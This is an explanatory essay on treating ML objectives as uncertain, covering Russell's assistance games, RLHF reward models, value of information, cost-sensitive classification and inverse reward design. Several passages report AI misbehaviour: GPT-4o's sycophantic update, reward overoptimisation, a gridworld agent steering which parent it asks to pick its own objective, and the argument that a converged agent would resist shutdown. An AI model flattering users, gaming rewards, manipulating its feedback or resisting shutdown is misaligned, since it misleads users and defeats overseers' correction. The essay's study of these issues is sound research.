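# How machine learning practice would change if engineers treated the objective as uncertain

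## What it means for an objective to be uncertain, and when it matters

In machine learning, the objective is whatever engineers train or select a system to maximise or minimise. It can be a loss, which adds up a model's errors, a reward, which scores what the model does, or a product figure such as the share of users who return the next day. Engineers usually write the objective down once and treat it as correct. Under objective uncertainty, the system or the team behind it assigns probabilities to a range of possible objectives rather than treating one as correct.

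The best-known advocate of treating the objective as uncertain is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He calls the usual practice the "standard model". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes it as a division of labour in which people define the objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it. A route planner gets a cost function and returns the route that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

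Russell thinks the standard model works for chess, where the rules define winning, but fails in most real-world settings because nobody can state an objective completely and correctly outside the laboratory. When the stated objective leaves something out, a more capable machine does more damage. His favourite illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. His everyday example is a social media feed that maximises clicks, which he argues can raise its score in a way nobody asked for, by making its users more predictable.

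His alternative rests on three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which he restates in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Behaviour here includes choices, requests, permissions, inaction, and even the objects and institutions people have made. A command becomes one more piece of evidence. On the podcast Practical AI in 2020, Russell described a robot sent for coffee in a hotel where a cup costs $15. Under the standard model the robot buys the coffee, whereas under Russell's it has learned that the person would like coffee but little about how they trade coffee against money, so it checks. As he put it, the machine "knows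 that it doesn't know" what the objectives are. The mathematical version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person can see.

The standard model is a special case of this scheme, for tasks where the objective can be written out in full. Russell still thinks such tasks are rare. In October 2026 he told the news site The Information that a machine that knows exactly what people want is an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview.

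### Where objectives enter a pipeline

Engineers use at least seven objectives, rather than one, to turn raw text into a released chatbot, and each is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that they use in place of what people want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

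The model first learns to predict text, and engineers then fine-tune it on good responses written by people or other models. The training loss measures how closely the model's output matches those examples, not how useful the output is. Russell pointed out on the podcast that engineers who keep the default loss are still choosing one.

People also write some rewards by hand, such as tests that a program must pass or a rubric for a good answer. OpenAI's list of considerations for GPT-4o included whether responses were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how models should behave. Somebody also had to decide how much each signal counts, and those weights are part of the objective too. Grading has since shifted towards machines. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that a grader, usually itself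 an AI, now checks a model's actions against a preference model, a "spec" or a "constitution", and training rewards the model accordingly.

Other rewards come from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons so that it can score any response. In the usual Bradley–Terry version, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response. The labels reflect what the raters were told to look for and what they noticed. The fitted scores represent a different objective, because the model has to extrapolate to every response that nobody compared.

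Policy training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) notes that engineers estimate the score from a limited set of comparisons and then optimise it "as if it were the objective". It cites a controlled 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which the reward model's score kept rising as training moved the policy further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The gold reward, which came from a stronger held-out reward model and stood in for true quality, rose at first and then fell. This pattern is called overoptimisation, and the training score alone would not have revealed it.

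Once the chatbot is in use, each request has its own objective. A user who asks for a shorter version of an essay hasn't said which paragraphs matter, so the model either asks or guesses.

The last two objectives, the product metric and the launch decision, belong to the company. A product metric summarises how people respond to the product. For GPT-4o, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company then uses the metrics to decide whether to launch. If a team commits in advance to deciding an A/B test (a trial that gives two versions to two random groups of users) by one metric or one weighted mix of metrics, that measure is called the overall evaluation criterion.

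The April 2025 update went wrong at several of these points. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured flattery. Users in the A/B test liked the model, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called that the wrong decision. The added reward and the A/B test both relied on user feedback, so the test was unlikely to catch the error of rewarding agreeable answers.

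A company can also put another objective ahead of the case for shipping, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

### Doubt about facts, doubt about goals

Engineers are used to uncertainty about outcomes. A weather model gives a 30% chance of rain, and a medical model gives a range for how long a patient will live. Russell notes that AI researchers began to account for uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions in the 1980s, but kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. He finds this hard to explain, because they were working on problems such as recommending medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, families, hospitals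 and insurers differ and nobody knows them in advance.

One way to distinguish uncertainty about the objective from uncertainty about facts is to imagine knowing every consequence of each choice. If a doctor knows that one treatment gives a patient four years in good health and another gives seven years with constant nausea, but still cannot say which to prescribe, the remaining doubt is about the objective. In a real pipeline, the two kinds of uncertainty get mixed. When a rater prefers a wrong answer because the mistake was hard to spot, the label contains a factual error, which the reward model will learn as though it were a preference.

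Uncertainty can also be divided into epistemic and aleatoric, and the distinction determines what kind of data would help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that would remain even with more data of the same kind. Suppose ten people compare two replies and six prefer the first. The standard error on that 60% is about 15 percentage points, so the true share could well be half or three quarters. With 10,000 people and the same split, the standard error falls to half a point, which nearly eliminates the epistemic uncertainty about the share. But 40% of the raters still prefer the other reply. That disagreement is aleatoric, and asking more people the same question would not remove it.

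Both kinds of uncertainty appear in the model of RLHF that Wang and colleagues use. Each user has their own hidden reward function, so rewards vary across the population, and the learned reward model estimates the population's average reward from finite data. But much of the uncertainty that looks aleatoric from the training set is easy to resolve in a conversation, because a user can say whether they want a long or short answer, which more raters could not reveal.

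To take uncertainty about the objective into account, a system has to quantify it. One common method is a reward ensemble, in which engineers train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Another is a Bayesian reward model, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters and therefore over its scores. Either method is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur.

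### Why averaging makes the uncertainty disappear

By default, a system with several candidate rewards behaves no more carefully than a system with one, for a simple algebraic reason.

Take two candidate reward functions, r₁ with probability p and r₂ with probability 1 − p. A policy π gives each response y the probability π(y). Its expected reward under both kinds of chance is

p · Σ π(y) r₁(y) + (1 − p) · Σ π(y) r₂(y) = Σ π(y) · [p r₁(y) + (1 − p) r₂(y)].

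The bracket on the right is an ordinary reward function, the average of the two candidates. Every policy has the same expected score under the uncertain pair as under their average, so the best policy is also the same. More generally, Wang and colleagues state in their Proposition 2.1 that for any probability distribution P over reward functions, with mean r̄, the value of every policy π satisfies J_P(π) = J_r̄(π). The equality still holds with the usual penalty on KL divergence, because the penalty does not contain the reward.

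If a team trains five reward models and then trains a system to maximise their mean, the system is trained on a single reward model. That model may be better than any of the five, but averaging removes their disagreement, which was the reason for having five, before the system's training starts.

A small example shows what gets lost. A system must choose between two replies, and it considers two candidate rewards equally likely.

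| | First candidate reward | Second candidate reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reply B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A system that maximises average value picks A, which averages 5, over B, which averages 4. It would make the same choice if it were certain that A was worth 5 and B was worth 4, although in the uncertain case there is an even chance that A is worthless.

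A deliberately cautious system that ranks replies by their worst case picks B instead. Pessimism, a milder form of caution, lowers a reply's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. The standard deviation of A's score is 5 and that of B's is 0, so subtracting more than a fifth of the standard deviation puts B ahead. Half the time, choosing B for either reason means giving up a reply worth 10 for one worth 4. Wang and colleagues prefer to guard against regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one under the same candidate objective. A is again the better choice on that measure, because its worst shortfall is 4 and B's is 6.

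The numbers in the table also have to share a scale. Doubling every score under the second candidate doesn't change its ranking of B above A, but B now beats A on average, 6 to 5. Boutilier (2003) warned that "expected expected utility", the rule of averaging over uncertain utility functions, gives decisions that are sensitive to how each function is represented. Comparisons between responses to a prompt do not by themselves fix a common unit for two separately trained reward models, so an engineer who averages the models' scores is choosing how much weight a point from each one gets, perhaps without noticing.

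### What an answer is worth

The algebra depended on the policy being fixed before anyone found out which reward was right. If the system can find out first, its response can vary with the answer, and the two sums no longer reduce to one.

Suppose the system in the example can ask a question before it sends anything. If the answer points to the first candidate, it sends A and scores 10. Otherwise it sends B and scores 4. Its expected score is 7, before subtracting for the delay and annoyance of asking. Without asking, its best expected score was 5. The difference, 2, is the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the system gets the answer to a question first. Asking makes sense if the delay and annoyance amount to less than 2 on the same scale.

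The value of a free and truthful answer is never negative. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this for reward functions in a few lines. The expected reward from choosing after hearing the answer is the average of the maxima, here (10 + 4)/2 = 7, while the expected reward from choosing before hearing it is the maximum of the averages, here 5. The first can never be lower than the second, because someone who knows the answer can ignore it and choose as they would have without it.

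The value of asking can also be zero. If A scores 10 or 5 instead of 10 or 0, the system is still unsure what A is worth, but A beats B either way, so the question wastes the user's time. Asking helps only if an answer could change the choice. In the original example, with p as the probability of the first candidate, A is the better bet whenever p is above 0.4. The value of asking peaks at that point, at 2.4, and falls to 0.4 when p is 0.9. Calibration therefore matters most near the switching point. A system that assigns the first candidate a probability of 50% when the correct figure is 30% sends A when B is the better bet.

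A question quickly loses value as the user's answer becomes less reliable. If the answer is right 80% of the time, the system's expected value is 6 and the question is worth 1, half of what it would be worth with a fully reliable answer. At 60% the question is worth nothing, because even an answer that the second candidate is right gives the system no reason to choose B.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates the same trade-off in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares. An agent can collect money, worth 10 if its correct career is banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its correct career is doctor. Both careers are equally likely at first, and the agent can learn which is correct by walking to one of its parents, losing 0.1 per step. If the agent can take only one object, and each is worthless in the other career, going straight for the money earns 5 on average,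 while asking first earns 5.5 before subtracting the penalty for extra steps. Asking is therefore better if it adds fewer than five steps. But if the parents would give different answers, an agent that accepts whatever it hears can raise its expected score by going to the parent more likely to say "banker". The agent is then choosing its objective, and the inequality above doesn't rule this out, because it depends on the answer revealing something already settled.

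Besides asking the user, a company can learn by releasing a model to 1% of its users before deciding whether to release it to everyone, provided that the trial measures the thing in doubt and the company can still withdraw the model. If a refusal scores 3 whatever the true reward is, it is just another reply like B, and the average reward determines whether to send it. Abstaining makes use of the uncertainty when it hands the case to somebody who knows more. In the off-switch game, a small model in which a robot can let a person shut it down, the value of deferring depends on the person knowing more than the robot.

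Russell accepts the averaging result. He writes that if nothing can resolve the uncertainty, it can be "integrated out" of the problem, leaving an equivalent problem with a definite, average objective. This step is invalid once further evidence can arrive, and he says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the system is operating. A pipeline that gathers all its preference data beforehand, averages it and ships a policy that never queries anyone therefore remains within the standard model, however many reward functions went into the average.

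The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an agent that learns about its reward will eventually have nothing left to learn. It will then maximise the average reward under its remaining beliefs, which amounts to having a known objective, and will have the usual reasons to resist being switched off. Rohin Shah, who summarised the objection alongside Russell's book, replied that this is a problem only if those final beliefs are wrong. An agent that has correctly learned what people want already knows that they do not want to be killed. Russell's answer is that the agent should never give any hypothesis about human preferences a probability of zero, and should add more complex hypotheses when the simple ones stop fitting the evidence. Shah thought this could work in principle but might require too much computation. The worry is more immediate for present-day reward models, because their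 only candidates are those produced by a few training runs on the same comparisons. If all of them score flattery highly, the measured uncertainty will be small, and a system that asks people only when it is unsure will not ask them about flattery.

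## Loss functions when the costs of errors are unknown

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its loss function sets how much each kind of mistake counts. Russell told Practical AI that almost everybody uses a uniform loss, which treats all errors as equally bad, because competitions count errors without weighting them by severity. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate categories for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which differ slightly in the shape of the ear, so confusing them hardly matters. Google's software once labelled a person as a gorilla, and Russell puts the damage to the company's reputation in the billions of dollars. He blames a uniform loss, which counts that mistake the same as confusing the two terriers.

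Engineers can't write down the real cost of every error because there are too many. ImageNet has more than 20,000 categories, so a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible label has over 400 million entries, and nobody knows their values. Russell concludes that the objective is uncertain and that the system needs a probability distribution over possible cost tables. In 2020 he said that nobody had worked out how to write down such a distribution, though it would clearly have structure. For example, mistaking a dog for a cat probably has about the same cost whatever the dog's breed, while mistaking a bus for an insect may be more embarrassing. If the classes fall into 100 groups, and the cost of a mistake depends only on the two groups involved, the table needs only 10,000 distinct values instead of over 400 million.

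Russell expects a classifier that is uncertain about the costs of its errors to behave differently from an ordinary one. It could ask a user whether calling a cat a dog is worse than calling an apple an orange, or refuse to label a picture when a wrong guess would be too dangerous.

If pᵢ is the probability that the true class is i, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of answering j when the truth is i, then answering j has an expected cost of Σ pᵢCᵢⱼ. As with uncertain rewards, a system that must decide now needs only the average of each cost, but it needs the full distribution to work out which cost is worth asking about. Withholding a label therefore takes much less information than choosing what to ask. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 98% chance of showing a gorilla and a 2% chance of showing a person, and that labelling a person as a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a photograph unlabelled.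 The "gorilla" label then has 20 times the expected cost of no label, so rough averages are enough for the system to withhold it.

### Thresholds, referrals and a scan

With two classes, the costs determine a single threshold. Let a false alarm cost F and a missed case cost M, and let correct answers cost nothing. If the probability of a tumour is p, answering "clear" costs pM on average and answering "tumour" costs (1 − p)F. "Tumour" is the cheaper answer when

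p > F / (F + M).

Equal costs put the threshold at 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%.

The system may also be able to refer the case to a doctor, at cost R. Referral has the lowest expected cost when R is below both pM and (1 − p)F, that is, when p lies between R/M and 1 − R/F. C. K. Chow's rule covers the case where every error has the same cost E. Under this rule, the system should answer only if its most likely class has a probability of at least 1 − R/E.

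Suppose a scan has a 4% chance of showing a tumour. The loss is 5 for a false alarm and 2 for a referral. The loss for a missed tumour is uncertain, and the team thinks 10 and 1,000 are equally likely.

| | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 1,000 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "clear" | 0.4 | 40 | 20.2 |
| Answer "tumour" | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Refer to a doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A classifier that picks the most likely class would clear the scan, which is the choice with the highest expected cost. Referral has the lowest, at 2. If the team could learn the true cost of a miss first, it would clear the scan when that cost is low, at an expected cost of 0.4, and refer it when that cost is high, at a cost of 2. The average is 1.2, which is 0.8 less than the cost of always referring, so the value of information is 0.8.

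Without the option of referral, the same knowledge would be worth 2.2, because a team that lacked it would have to answer "tumour" at a cost of 4.8. A good fallback therefore makes it less urgent to settle the costs. For many scans the knowledge is worth nothing, because the decision is the same whichever cost is right. The system should refer a scan with a 30% probability of tumour and answer "clear" at 0.1%. Knowing the cost of a miss could change the decision only when the probability is between 0.2% and 20%. But once a hospital has settled that cost, it can use the figure for every later scan, whereas each referral adds a new cost.

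Averaging the thresholds instead of the costs is an easy mistake here. Leaving referral aside, the threshold is 33% if a miss costs 10 and 0.5% if it costs 1,000. Those average about 17%, and at that threshold the scan would count as clear. Averaging the costs first gives a threshold of 5/510, or about 1%, and the scan counts as a tumour. A threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so averaging thresholds ignores how much more is at stake when a miss costs 1,000.

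Abstaining also depends on a good measure of which cases are doubtful. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, kept only each classifier's most confident predictions and found that the cost-weighted error generally fell as they kept fewer. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) links the loss in a task to the uncertainty measure that should decide when to abstain, and different measures did best on different tasks in its experiments. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) builds caution into the classifier itself, which picks the most likely class when it is confident and avoids risky labels when it is not. This classifier had lower costs than the leading cost-sensitive training method for deep networks at the time.

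### What the default loss already assumes

Russell's remark that almost everybody uses a uniform loss fairly describes how most classifiers choose a label and how most papers score them, but it is less true of training. The usual training loss is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The Brier score, another common measure, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. Both also amount to an average over many possible error costs.

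To see why, fix the scale so that the two costs add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and the best threshold is c. Suppose a model gives a healthy patient a tumour probability of s. It raises a false alarm whenever c is below s, and each false alarm costs c. Counting all values of c equally, the total is

∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2,

which is half the Brier score. For a patient who does have a tumour, the misses add up to (1 − s)²/2 in the same way. A model with a lower Brier score is therefore cheaper on average for someone who considers every value of c equally likely. Log loss is the same sum with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a cost ratio of 99 to 1 gets about 25 times the weight of equal costs. Accuracy puts all its weight on equal costs.

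An engineer who trains with log loss has not yet assumed that all errors are equally bad. That assumption usually comes later, when the system outputs the most likely class or the team picks the model with the highest accuracy.

Researchers seldom evaluate models over a range of costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. More than half of the papers on two-class problems at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML. The health papers most often reported AUC-ROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUC-ROC suits a hospital that has to rank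 patients for a limited number of beds. For independent decisions, it implicitly weights the possible costs by the model's own distribution of scores, so the weight given to a missed cancer depends on the model being evaluated.

Averaging over every possible cost is also flawed, because it includes costs that no doctor would accept, such as a false alarm being 99 times as bad as a missed cancer. Flores and colleagues therefore derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range. They tried these versions on breast cancer prevention, where guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen once a patient's estimated risk passes 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. These thresholds imply that failing to treat a future cancer is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

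One comparison included two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One XGBoost version used an internal threshold of 2% during training. It was the worst of the four across all costs, with a log loss of 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others, but the best between 1.66% and 3%, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. A team that knew only the disputed range could have picked the right model without settling the dispute, but would have rejected that model if it had used the standard score.

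### A prior over error costs

If a standard loss contains a hidden distribution over costs, engineers could choose that distribution on purpose. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, do this by treating the costs of both errors as random and using the expected cost as the training loss. For a predicted probability p and an outcome y of 1 or 0, the gradient of this loss, which determines how training adjusts the model, is

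(p − y) · w(p).

The weight w(p) is the probability density of the cost ratio at p, multiplied by the average total stake at that ratio. Averaging the scan's thresholds left out the stake.

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for the weight because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that set its centre and spread. Beta(1, 1) is flat and gives squared error. As both parameters shrink towards zero, the result approaches log loss. When they are equal and very large, the weight concentrates on equal costs, and the loss in effect counts errors. A team could ask doctors for a best guess at the cost ratio and a margin of error, then use the answers to set the parameters.

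Experimental results do not fit this idea well. Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, reports a comparison of 63 Beta losses under 99 cost scenarios, on six tasks such as telling birds from frogs in noisy images. The loss that matched a scenario rarely gave the best result for it, or even a competitive one. Beta(25, 25) did best overall, ranking in the top ten for 53% of the scenarios. As a belief about costs, Beta(25, 25) means being quite confident that the two errors are about equally bad, with a standard deviation of only 7 percentage points.

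Beta(25, 25) also did well on ordinary measures. A model trained with it distinguished birds from frogs with 74.7% accuracy, against 72.2% for one trained with log loss. Across nine datasets, it had an average accuracy rank of 1.22 among four losses, against 3.28 for log loss. Its lead over training with log loss was statistically significant whether models were scored by accuracy or by log loss, but its leads over the other two losses were not significant. All the tasks involved images, and none had severely imbalanced classes.

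If these losses worked because their priors described the costs, priors that matched the costs should have won more often. The gradient suggests another possible explanation, that concentrating training on borderline images is a good way to train these networks. Beta(25, 25) does this because its weight peaks at 50%. The results support trying Beta losses but give little reason to think that a more accurate prior over costs produces a better-trained model.

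### Probabilities first, costs afterwards

Engineers who do know the costs often build them into training by making errors on the important class count for more. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this method with training on ordinary log loss and then adjusting the predicted probabilities to reflect the costs. They used deep neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays and vision transformers to classify small photographs from the CIFAR datasets. In each main test, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They ran each method five times and scored both on the weighted loss that the weighted models had trained on.

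| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

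Applying the costs after training beat weighted training in every case, and its worst run beat the best weighted run in every case except infiltration. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score that gives weighted credit for correct labels rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that training does: it extracts information from the images, and it determines how the output responds to that information. Weighting gets the response right but weakens the pressure to extract information. With weights w and true class probabilities q, the best output for class y is

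w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k.

At a weight of 99 to 1, a scan with a 4% chance of pneumonia should get an output of about 80%. A 50% chance becomes 99%, and a 90% chance becomes 99.9%. Learning to tell a 50% case from a 90% case therefore barely changes the output, and over much of the range better predictions reduce the loss very little. If a model trained without weights has learned good probabilities, the engineer can apply the same formula afterwards without losing that detail.

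The costs still have to come in somewhere. Weighted training clearly beat ordinary training when nobody adjusted the ordinary model's predictions.

Weighting was also unreliable in other experiments, though it did not always hurt. Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of putting costs into training on four real datasets, and none consistently beat ordinary log loss. Weighting cut the cost-weighted error from 4.16% to 3.55% on spotting injuries on turkeys in barn photographs. On telling wild plants from cultivated ones, it raised the error from 10.39% to 11.08% when they froze the image network, but lowered it from 9.34% to 8.77% when they retrained the whole network.

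The strongest argument for putting costs into training comes from small models. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, construct a problem with two input features where the best boundary between the classes is a straight line whose slope depends on the costs. A linear model trained without costs learns the wrong slope. Changing its threshold afterwards shifts the line without rotating it, so some errors remain at any threshold. Training with a suitable loss that includes the costs finds the right line. The paper also reports similar gaps on standard datasets, mostly with very simple models. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the two approaches would lead to the same decisions. The breast cancer example fits this pattern, since a model trained with a 2% threshold performed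 poorly overall but well where it mattered.

Applying costs afterwards also requires trustworthy probabilities, which calibration alone does not guarantee. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that calibration controls averages, so a calibrated model can give the same probability to cases with different odds. Suppose half the scans with a predicted tumour probability of 4% have a true probability of 0.1%, and the other half 7.9%. The 4% is perfectly calibrated, and the system refers all these scans at a cost of 2 each. With the finer probabilities, it would clear the first half at an expected cost of about 0.5 each and refer the rest at 2 each, for an average of 1.25. The saving of 0.75 per scan is almost as large as the 0.8 from learning the true cost of a miss. A team with limited time might therefore gain as much from improving its probabilities as from refining its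 cost estimates.

For a large model, the evidence favours training with a proper scoring rule, checking the probabilities in the range where decisions change, and applying the costs at decision time. For a small model, engineers have good reason to compare this approach directly with cost-weighted training. Keeping the costs separate also lets a team revise uncertain costs without retraining, and lets people with different priorities use the same prediction. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer patients who agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, and so can reach different decisions from the same probability.

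### Estimating the costs

Fraud detection has costs that a bank can look up: missing a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, and investigating a false alarm costs staff time. For most tasks nobody keeps such a record. Kang and Mussmann suggest that the labels already contain some of the missing information. If ten people split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, but if they agree 10–0, getting it wrong is a clear failure. Their formula sets the cost of an error to the absolute value of

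log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)),

which makes a mistake on the unanimous comment about seven times as costly as one on the split comment.

Weighting errors by rater agreement can change how good a classifier looks. A simple model got 5.3% of comments wrong, but those mistakes made up only 1.8% of the total cost at stake, because most fell on comments that people also disagreed about. The formula assumes that agreement indicates importance. Kang and Mussmann warn that unanimous raters may share a bias, and that a comment may look ambiguous only because the people it affects are missing from the pool of raters. They recommend recruiting diverse raters and checking whether low agreement is associated with particular groups.

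Having a language model rate each case instead would be cheaper, but in their tests such ratings were a poor substitute for human votes. The rank correlation between the costs derived from each was only 0.09 for comments and 0.25 for turkey photographs, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Votes also don't measure the relative harm of the two kinds of error, which mattered most in the scan example. The formula gives the same penalty for removing a comment that everyone considers harmless as for keeping one that everyone considers toxic. If ten radiologists agree about a scan, their votes show that the case is clear, but not whether a missed tumour is twice or 200 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio has to come from evidence about consequences and from the people who would bear them.

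## Hand-written rewards, tests and rubrics read as evidence

Engineers who write a reward by hand have to put numbers on things nobody has measured, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a bump in the road. They usually write a first version, watch what the system does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right, so the result reflects the situations they happened to watch. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that a system should treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it.

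In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, and it works. The robot later encounters lava in use. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight in.

### Working backwards from the written reward

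Rewards in this model are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Alice wrote the weights v, and the weights w describe what she really wants. Let φ(v) be the average feature counts of a robot that plans with v on the training map. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ(v), the sum of each count times its true weight.

The main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

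P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at very high values she always writes one of the best available. Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every reward v′ that she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward, starting from a prior P(w):

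P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

Suppose the training map has a route over ten squares of dirt and a shortcut of six squares, four of them grass. Each square costs 1 to cross. Alice either minds grass, at an extra cost of 3 per square, or doesn't, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. The dirt route is worth −10 in both cases, while the shortcut is worth −18 if she minds grass and −6 if she doesn't. Alice can write a grass penalty, which sends the robot over the dirt, or leave it out, which sends the robot over the shortcut. With β at 0.5, she would write the penalty 98% of the time if she minds grass and 12% of the time if she doesn't. Once the robot sees the penalty, its probability that she minds grass rises from 50% to 89%.

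The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. Each route has the same value under a true reward that gives lava a weight of −100 as under an otherwise identical one that gives it 0, so the lava weight doesn't affect the exponential or Z. The robot's belief about the lava weight therefore stays at its prior, even though Alice's reward sets that weight to 0. Similarly, if two features always occurred together in training, Alice's reward is evidence only about their combined weight.

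A system can reason this way only if it knows where Alice tested her reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown and the written reward as derived from it, but assumes that the written reward depends on the environment only through the true reward. A system that made this assumption could not work out which features the designer had overlooked.

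A robot that maximised the average reward would ignore its own uncertainty, for the reason given earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled reward weights from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst sample. They also had to decide which behaviour gets zero reward, because shifting every feature by a constant can change which plan is best in the worst case, though not which is best on average. In their tests, the best choice was the average behaviour from training, which makes the robot fall back on something close to what it did in training.

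"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. A robot that treated its reward as evidence and planned cautiously ran into lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 noisy readings per square. It still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward to the raw readings. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

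The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, since an unexpected pot of gold is as unfamiliar to it as lava. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would describe what Alice wants.

### Choosing what to ask the designer

Z is the hard part of the formula to compute. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave under one reward that Alice might have written, and the number of such rewards may be infinite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible rewards. The other sums over routes instead of rewards, which is equivalent to assuming that Alice demonstrated the training behaviour β times.

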